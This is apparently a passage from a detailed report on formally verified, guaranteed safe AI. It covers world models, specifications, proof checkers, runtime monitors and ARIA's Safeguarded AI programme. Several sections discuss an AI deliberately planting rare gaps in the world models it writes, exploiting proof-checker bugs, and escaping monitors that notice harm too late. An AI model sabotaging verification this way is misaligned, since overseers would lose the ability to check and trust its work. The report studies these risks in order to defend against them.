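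In a harder version, the language model had no access to the hidden cards, even in the recorded matches. Tests could then check only whether the program reproduced what a player had observed, and a program could pass them with the wrong rules for what the player didn't see. Models of society face the same problem because much of what matters, such as what people believe, is hidden.

A model in code has advantages over a trained simulator such as Genie 3. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can inspect it, replay it and verify it separately from the AI that wrote it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Frasch (2026) found that such models stayed exact over 20 steps, while a trained neural network's errors built up until its predictions were useless. Frasch limits the claim to domains where someone can write down the dynamics, which nobody can yet do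 for a bank run.

### A rule that the tests missed

Developers usually accept an AI-written model once it perfectly predicts a sample of recorded steps, but a model can pass this test while missing an important rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an example from a small board game, where a tiebreak rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A model without this rule can score perfectly on a test of random games, and it was at least 98% accurate on the positions that a competent player considers. A player who planned with it won only 40.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for one who planned with the true rules.

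Aguilar Martín summarises the risk in a formula:

danger = c(1 − r)ᴺ,

where c is the cost of lacking the rule, r is the chance that the rule matters in a random game, and N is the number of games in the test. Here c is about 0.091, the gap between the two win rates, and r is 0.025. A test of 20 random games has a 60% chance of missing the rule, while a test of 200 has a chance of less than 1%. But if the rule mattered in only one game in 10,000, even 200 games would miss it 98% of the time.

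When the written rules left out the tiebreak, GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it never inferred it from examples, even when given more examples or ones chosen to show it. They only translated the rules they were given. Newer models may do better, and WorldCoder did infer the rules of simpler puzzles. Still, the result is a concern for world modelling, because nobody has written rules for how an epidemic or an economy works.

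Testing on better-played matches can help. In a second game, a faulty model passed a test of 2,000 random matches and then lost every game. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random matches with one played by a competent player who knew the true rules, the model failed the test. The equivalent for a world model would be to let a capable AI act in the real world and observe the results, but a safety proof is supposed to come before that.

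### Writing specifications

AI systems have also become better at turning a description in English into a formal specification. In VeriContest's original tests, GPT-5.5 did this correctly on its first attempt for 48% of problems, although it wrote correct programs for 92%. Sosso and colleagues report that the best AI agent wrote an arguably valid specification for up to 98.8% of entries in CLEVER, a different set of problems. The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected those judgements for the best agent.

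Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. These errors are why the agents' official score was only 59 out of 161. On entries where the benchmark's own material was sound, the three agents completed between 75% and 96% of the tasks.

Another 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable meaning, and a proof cannot show which one the writer intended. For example, "Return the largest number in the list" does not specify what to do with an empty list.

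CLEVER requires a proof that the AI's specification and the human one are equivalent. Sosso and colleagues point out that if no program could satisfy either specification, the two still count as equivalent and pass. A safety specification could fail in a similar way if its condition never holds. For example, any system satisfies "if the temperature is below absolute zero, shut down" without doing anything.

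When Serbanuta and colleagues translated VeriContest's specifications for their own verifier, they tested the translations on outputs known to be right and on outputs with deliberate errors. This worked for 658 of the 1,007 specifications. An AI agent reviewed about 210 of the other 349 and found no mistakes.

Such tests suit short programs because someone can say which outputs are right. A specification for open-ended action has to define what counts as harm and set how much risk is acceptable. An AI can point out cases that a draft misses or treats inconsistently, but people disagree about harm and acceptable risk, and choosing between their views is partly political.

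### Fitting a model to the world

Mathematicians could check the Riemann proof in a day because the files contained everything they needed. A model of a cell or an epidemic has to match the real cell or epidemic, so it can't be checked from its files alone. In their model of a bacterium, Thornburg and colleagues had to work around genes of unknown function and missing measurements, as even a better programmer would have had to.

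AI can still reduce the labour involved. It can search published papers for measurements, fit a model to them, and suggest the experiment that would best distinguish two theories. It may also work out what some of the unknown genes do. But a biologist needs an experiment to confirm such a theory, and AI cannot shorten an experiment that must run for a fixed time, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

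The same holds for showing that a model is rarely wrong, which can take hundreds of thousands of independent trials. An AI could quickly run that many in a simulator, but the simulator is itself a model, so the trials would show only that the two models agree.

### Whether the help comes too late

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but expected it to help little with models and specifications before superintelligence. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on subjects such as physics, biology and brain mapping without producing models good enough for the proofs advocates want. An AI as capable as a human expert would in effect add more experts, and Dickson doubted that even several orders of magnitude more would be enough. If decisive help needs superintelligence, it will come after the dangers the proofs were meant to prevent.

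Ammann replied that a useful assistant for formal modelling was much closer. Like a coding assistant, it would draft parts of a model, suggest changes, and look for surprising consequences that help a human expert spot mistakes. Besides WorldCoder, Ammann pointed to a benchmark of formal competition mathematics, on which the best score had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

Ammann was right about proofs and, if anything, too cautious. Less than two years later, AI had gone from competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis. Dickson had largely conceded this point, but the way it happened weakens the rest of Dickson's argument, which reasons as if AI would match experts at everything before surpassing them at anything. AI models solved famous open problems in the same year that GPT-5.4 failed to work out one rule of a small board game. AI can therefore give decisive help with one job well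 before it becomes superintelligent.

The Fermat proof also shows that AI can overcome a shortage of skilled labour where that is the main obstacle. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant. Dozens of Claude agents, building partly on that project's work, finished the formalisation in 11 days.

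Dickson's forecast has held up better for models of bodies and societies. WorldCoder and its successors have succeeded in worlds that run on exact rules, which somebody had usually written down. The main obstacles to modeling living things and societies are missing measurements and missing science, and it is not clear that even a superintelligence could fill those gaps without experiments.

The order in which AI gains abilities may matter more than when it gains them. An AI that could accurately model how people respond to persuasion could probably use the same knowledge to manipulate them, so it would already need containing by the time it could help. An AI that models a power grid or a memory chip doesn't need that knowledge. Ammann's 2026 plan leaves open how much AI can help developers, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are. It also raises the question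 of whether the most advanced models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

### Errors and planted gaps

An AI that writes a world model may make mistakes, and an AI with harmful aims might introduce errors on purpose. It could leave one mechanism out of the model, and every proof about the model would still be valid. For example, if a model of a power grid omitted a safety switch that disconnects a city when two particular lines overload together, the verifier would approve an action that overloads both lines.

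Random tests are a poor defence against this, because whoever plants the gap can choose how rare it is. By Aguilar Martín's formula, if the gap affects one test case in a million, 100,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. For this reason, Ammann wants human experts to write world models with AI assistance, rather than leaving the writing to AI alone. The experts would be able to read the result.

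An AI could also target the proof checker. In Lean, a small program called the kernel must approve every proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good at finding bugs in the kernel and in other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this without being asked.

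Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also created one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming standard set theory, which nearly all mathematicians accept. Checking proofs is therefore close to a solved problem, even when nobody trusts the AI that wrote them.

### How much people can audit

To check the Riemann proof, people still had to read the formal statement of the hypothesis, but not the 17 million lines of code, because an error in the code would have made the proof fail. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library,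 and the proof passed several independent checkers.

A safety theorem states that, in world model M, the system never violates specification S. M is part of the statement, so checking the proof does not show whether M is right. An expert reviewing 100 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, to read a million-line model once. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

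For auditing a model, the number of separate rules matters more than the number of variables. The heated block has a billion variables, but an auditor can read its one rule in a minute. The model of the bacterium has more than 7,200 reactions. Auditing them at ten minutes each would take more than 1,200 hours, and the auditor still could not confirm the reactions that Thornburg and colleagues had to assume.

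Sometimes an AI can reduce what people have to read. When Claude's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, they wrote thousands of intermediate statements, and Lean checked that these proved the theorem. An AI could similarly write a small world model and prove that it is a sound abstraction of a larger one, so that people would have to trust only the larger model. This helps if the larger model follows from a few well-tested laws, as it might for a memory chip, but there is no trusted larger model of a society.

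People are also unreliable auditors. The specifications in CLEVER describe short functions, and experts still got about half of them wrong. AI agents found the mistakes, so an audit that uses AI will probably catch more errors than one that doesn't. Ammann's programme is funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee the work of many agents.

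However, AI auditors may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the model. Both versions of GPT-5.4 missed the same tiebreak rule, so using one to check the other would not have helped. Developers could ask AI systems from different companies to model the same power grid separately, and then investigate every disagreement. This would expose the missing safety switch if at least one of the models included it. If the grid's records left out the switch, all the models might too, and someone would have to inspect the equipment.

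## Whether narrow domains and short horizons are enough

Developers can shrink a world model by limiting what an AI system does and how long it may act without a new check. An AI that only sets the output of power stations needs no model of viruses or rumours. If it has to renew its permission every few minutes, each proof may only have to cover those few minutes.

### Which domains qualify

Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI best suited to subjects that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate. He includes the management of power grids, supply chains and research processes, but excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that are more capable than those that already help criminals or terrorists cause large-scale harm, but that could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation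 alone.

Dalrymple's original 2024 plan for the British programme gave more exact criteria. Scientists should broadly agree on how the domain works and be able to measure it in enough detail. Small differences in the starting state should not lead to large errors in the predictions. The main difficulty should be the number of components. The problem should come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to so large that solving it would change the industry. There should be an existing controller or forecast to compare with.

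Some of the applications listed in the same plan fit these criteria poorly. Matching electricity supply to demand fits well, but weather prediction and epidemics do not, because weather is chaotic and epidemics depend on how people react. Research planning fits partly, because a model can cover budgets, deadlines and the order in which tasks must be done, but not what an experiment will find.

Power grids are probably the best candidate. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators already plan for bad conditions instead of typical days, and have alarms, protective equipment and fallback procedures. But according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), most AI agents built for grids rely on trusted calculation software but have no separate step that checks the final result and fails safely.

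### Whether many narrow guarantees add up

Ammann answers the charge of narrowness by arguing that the method can be general even if each application is not. Teams could use the same modelling language and proof checker for a power grid, a water system and a drug supply chain. The guarantees can also be useful without covering everything, because each piece of infrastructure that is secured is one fewer target for a criminal or a rogue AI.

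Under Dalrymple's plan, governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. A rough estimate from a simplified game-theory model was that they would have reason to keep the agreement if it ended the period of acute danger within 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A few valuable domains might supply that 5%, but the agreement, not the proofs, would keep powerful AI from acting everywhere else.

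By May 2026, Ammann thought such an agreement had become less likely to come in time, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. General-purpose AI will therefore operate alongside the verified systems, and no proof will cover what it does.

Critics had objected to this from the start. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a commenter noted that the proposal began with superhuman AI, but that Omohundro's examples for society were proofs that prediction markets and voting schemes work as designed. The commenter thought such proofs were more feasible, but said that they would not address dangers such as AI-created bioweapons and so could not replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro replied that the modest projects were a first stage that the more ambitious ones depend on. Another commenter expected that an AI allowed to act only with a proof would be far too uncompetitive,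 and that most users would then choose an unrestricted one.

The critics are right that adding domains does not protect against open-ended AI action. Suppose guarantees cover 90% of a country's critical systems. A random fault would hit a guarded system nine times out of ten, but an attacker can look for the other 10%. An AI that persuades people to do something harmful may not touch any of the guarded systems. Infrastructure that is hard to break would still limit the damage from many attacks, so Ammann's weaker claim, that narrow guarantees reduce the danger, holds.

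### When one verified domain affects another

Real domains overlap. Dalrymple's plan gives the examples of a lockdown that changes electricity demand and a vaccine project that changes the course of an epidemic. A proof about the electricity grid therefore needs an assumption about lockdowns.

Engineers can turn such assumptions into a contract, in which each side promises to stay within certain limits and relies on the other's promise. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) describes one between a grid and an AI data centre. The grid operator works out a set of power-use schedules that the grid can safely handle. The data centre then arranges its computing jobs to stay within that set, without seeing the operator's full model. Finally, the operator checks the chosen plan against uncertainty in wind and solar output and in when training jobs will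 save their progress.

A contract between two parties can overlook something they share. Suppose two hospitals each have a proof that they will never run out of a drug. Each needs at most 40 doses a day, and both proofs rely on the same emergency supplier, which can deliver 60. The supplier can cover either hospital alone, but if a shortage leaves both needing 40 doses on the same day, it will be 20 short and at least one proof fails.

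Feedback between domains can also push them outside the limits that their proofs assume. Suppose that when a region loses some of its power, its output of spare parts falls by up to half that percentage, and that a shortage of parts takes up to 0.8 times its own percentage off the power supply. A 10% loss of power then costs 5% of the parts, which costs another 4% of the power, and so on. The total loss of power approaches

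10 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 16.7%.

A proof that the grid can withstand losses of up to 15% would cover the original fault but not its consequences. If the first factor were 1.5 instead of 0.5, each round of losses could be 20% larger than the one before, and the calculation would give no useful limit.

Ten domains have 45 possible pairs, and 100 domains have 4,950. The domains in most pairs hardly affect each other, but somebody has to establish which pairs are exceptions. The modelling language that Ammann wants would let teams combine models from different traditions, such as differential equations and probabilistic networks. This would make known connections easier to express but would not reveal unknown ones, such as the rumour that sets off a bank run.

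### A backup that can always take over

The black-box simplex architecture can use short-horizon checks to guarantee safety with no time limit. It pairs a main controller, which can be an AI that nobody understands, with a simple backup that engineers have verified. Before every action, a verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once, and it can succeed because the previous check confirmed that safety was still within its reach.

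Suppose an AI drives the braking car at a steady 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 m away and chooses a new action every half second. The backup applies the brakes fully, which slows the car by at least 6 m/s every second, so the car stops within 15²/12 = 18.75 m.

| Time | Distance to obstacle | Distance after another half second of AI driving | Could the backup still stop the car? | Who drives next |
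|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 32.5 m | Yes | The AI |
| 0.5 s | 32.5 m | 25 m | Yes | The AI |
| 1 s | 25 m | 17.5 m | No | The backup |

The car stops at least 6.25 m short of the obstacle. Each check looks only three seconds ahead, covering half a second of driving and up to 2.5 seconds of braking, but the guarantee lasts as long as the model holds. The car starts in a state from which the backup can stop it, and the AI may take only steps that end in another such state, so by induction the backup can always stop the car. If the AI proposed to speed up, the same check would account for the higher speed and hand over to the backup sooner.

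The verifier can check each action using only how far that action could move the car and what the brakes can do, without predicting the AI's goals or plans. But in systems where each check can establish only that recovery is very likely, the small chances of failure build up over many steps.

*Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) applies a similar idea to a microgrid, a small local power network. A safety layer sits between the network and whatever program schedules its power. It changes an unsafe command as little as possible, rather than switching to a backup. In simulations with severe swings in renewable power, the layer kept the voltage within limits and stopped a short-term energy store from overcharging or running too low.

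Larger grids are harder to protect this way. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that safety methods with theoretical guarantees are difficult to apply directly to grid control, partly because the actions are discrete and combine in so many ways. For example, twenty on/off switches have about a million possible settings.

The checks must also run at least as fast as the system. On the verification competition's power-grid problem, CORA took 60 times as long as the period it covered, so it could not approve a grid controller's actions as they happened. On the spacecraft problem, however, the fastest tool ran about 300 times faster than the flight. Dalrymple considered building such checks into an AI's training as well, but doubted that a verifier could be sound, fast enough for real time and suitable for training if the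 world model was at all complicated.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a slower version for systems that don't need a decision every second. Developers would deploy an AI for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier had approved another period. A shorter period is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one. The safe mode also has to be safe, so an AI that runs a power grid can't switch itself off if that would make the grid fail.

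### Actions that someone can undo

The braking car can always come to rest, but in other domains engineers have to create a state the system can return to. One of the hospitals, for example, uses at most 40 doses a day. If its emergency supplier takes ten days to deliver, a stock of 400 doses is enough to get through the wait. An AI that manages the orders can then try cheaper suppliers whenever the stock is at least 440, because even a day of heavy use leaves 400.

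The reserve of 400 doses serves the same purpose as the braking distance. The proof requires only a limit on daily use and a limit on delivery time, not a model of the AI or of the cheaper suppliers. An epidemic could break both limits at once by filling the hospital with patients and emptying the supplier's warehouse.

Other social and economic actions vary in how much a backup can restore.

| Action | Possible backup | What the backup cannot restore |
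|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | Hold the money for a day, so that someone can cancel | A deal that the delay has spoiled |
| Buying shares | Sell them again | Losses if the price has fallen |
| Changing a factory's schedule | Return to the old schedule | Orders that customers have cancelled |
| Giving a trial volunteer a new drug | Stop further doses | Harm from the doses already given |
| Sending a message to a million people | Send a correction | Whatever readers have already done |
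| Publishing the design of a weapon | None | Secrecy |

Limits can make some of these actions safer. A company that lets an AI invest at most £10,000 in ordinary shares, without borrowing, can lose at most £10,000, however badly the AI trades. Calculating this maximum loss doesn't require a model of the stock market. But it doesn't include other investors' losses. If thousands of AI systems have the same backup and it makes them all sell at once, they can cause a crash.

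For the last two actions in the table, the only reliable check is one made before the action. The verifier then has to judge what effects a text will have once people have read it, so it still needs a model of people.

### What a monitor notices too late

A runtime monitor that hands control to the backup can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to recover < time until the harm is done.

On the icy road, the brakes can slow the AI-driven car at only 2 m/s², so it needs 56.25 m to stop, but the backup takes over with 25 m left. Even if the monitor reacts instantly, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (40 km/h). To prevent the crash, the monitor would have had to detect the ice more than 56 m before the obstacle, perhaps with a temperature sensor or a brief brake test.

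Harm that passes from person to person can also spread faster than a monitor can respond. If a false message starts with 100 readers and its audience doubles every hour, it will have reached 3,200 people after five hours and about 100,000 after ten. Other harms show no early signs. If a drug's side effects take a decade to appear, observations will match the model's predictions for years even if the model is wrong.

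*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) illustrates one way to decide what needs checking in advance, using an invented example about an office building. At 13:20 an agent acting for the power grid asks the building to use 120 kW less between 14:00 and 16:00, and the building has 60 seconds to commit. The building's agent proposes letting the rooms warm up. A verifier checks every command before it reaches the equipment, assuming the pessimistic end of the model's error margin. It enforces an agreed range of 21 to 26 °C, which the tenants' agent may relax by up to one degree.

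The building's carbon emissions are instead audited afterwards, because a single event emits little carbon and forecasts of the grid's emissions are less certain than forecasts of room temperature. This is sensible for a small excess that the building can make up later, but an audit would not prevent large, permanent harm.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was to be the most direct practical test of guaranteed safe AI. In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple aimed to demonstrate, by the end of the programme, an AI system with quantitative safety guarantees that performed better and more robustly than existing operations in at least one narrow domain. Possible domains included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Full use of the system was to be worth billions of pounds.

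One strand would build the modelling language and proof checker. In another, a single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, including AI that helps write world models, AI that searches for proofs, and controllers trained to be easy to verify. A third would apply the results.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before the application deadline for its main phase. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it would have developed were likely to emerge without it. The £18 million went to the modelling and proof tools.

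ARIA then changed the applications strand as well. It says on its programme page that it will not fund a planned second round of cyber-physical applications and will concentrate on cybersecurity, where it considers the need greatest and most urgent. The original demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to provide powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but says that progress has disproved this.

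The new thesis Ammann published in May 2026 keeps the wider ambition but postpones it. Cyber-physical systems such as energy and transport networks are to follow as the tools mature. Scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the economy, are another future aim. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will invite more applications before then.

Projects from the first round of applications may continue to their planned end. One of them, SAILS, studies the supply of medicines. According to ARIA, its team at the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. ARIA gives no size for these models, so nobody can compare them with the systems in the verification competition. The first round also invited proposals on energy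 networks and clinical trials. It was mainly for finding out what users need and drafting models by hand before the programme's tools were ready, with verified controllers to come later.

### Why cybersecurity came first

In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, researchers built software with formally verified parts, including the operating-system kernel seL4. Ammann reports that these parts withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter.

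Formally verifying software has been difficult because the labour required grew quickly with the size of the software. AI's progress at finding proofs could remove that obstacle. In an interview, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control that now communicate over the internet. Developers also get results faster in software than in physical industries, which matters if dangerous AI will arrive soon.

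ARIA now invites teams to build critical software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group tries to break each finished system.

Interest has also shifted toward AI security. In late 2025 the newsletter *Progress in GSAI* changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still liked the guaranteed safe AI paper but found it "very scifi", and thought there was more to gain from easier and less controversial work on AI security.

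ARIA did not say it made the change because models of grids or supply chains proved too hard to build, so the change is poor evidence that the gap cannot be closed. It does suggest that the programme's leaders expect useful results sooner from software, and few critics would dispute that software is likely to produce them sooner.

Success with a firewall would be equally poor evidence that the gap can be closed. A firewall's world model has to describe a programming language, a processor and the messages an attacker can send, all of which people designed and documented. HACMS likewise tested whether attackers could break into the helicopter's computers, not whether the helicopter would fly safely.

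The cancelled round of cyber-physical projects could have provided better evidence. Dalrymple had asked for domains with problems of increasing size, so a successful project would have shown how large a model of a real grid or supply chain could become before verification failed.

### A bet on a lock

A smaller test, due on 31 December 2026, is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Goldhaber and Omohundro include it among the projects they suggest in *Provably Safe AI*. The lock suits both sides as a test because it is a small physical object that has to withstand a clever opponent, and modelling it doesn't require modelling society.

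Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try it, or that the lock would fail in design or manufacture, or be picked. Omohundro declined, saying he meant that such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Goldhaber breaks even on average if the lock has about a 9% chance of success.

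Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified lock design whose proof rules out mechanical picking, and has made at least three locks that match it. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and attackers must be able to study it in advance. If such locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, for example in an open contest at the hacking conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half the stake to charity.

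Part of the negotiation was about how to define "pick". Someone asked whether a purpose-built device that works the lock in a surprising way would count. Another participant replied that finding a definition without loopholes is a large part of the project. The two left disputes to an arbiter from the forum where they were writing.

A lock defeated in 2026 illustrates the problem, although it had no formal proof, as far as Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) shows, and so has no bearing on who wins. Omohundro had suggested separating the part of a lock that reads the key from the part that checks it. A commenter on the article proposed inserting random keys into a lock that copies the key's pattern and listening to how it reacts. To exclude that attack, a proof would have to model the sounds the lock makes or show that they reveal nothing.

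No verified design appears to be public as of early December 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. That result would show that, more than two years after the proposal, nobody had publicly completed a physical example much simpler than a power grid. It would not show that a provably unpickable lock is impossible, because the terms treat a lock that nobody attempted the same as one that failed. Finding proofs may not have been the main obstacle. Goldhaber and Omohundro list a formal model of mechanical engineering as a separate project, because mathematicians have formalised much of mathematics but many mechanical engineering practices still have no formal version.
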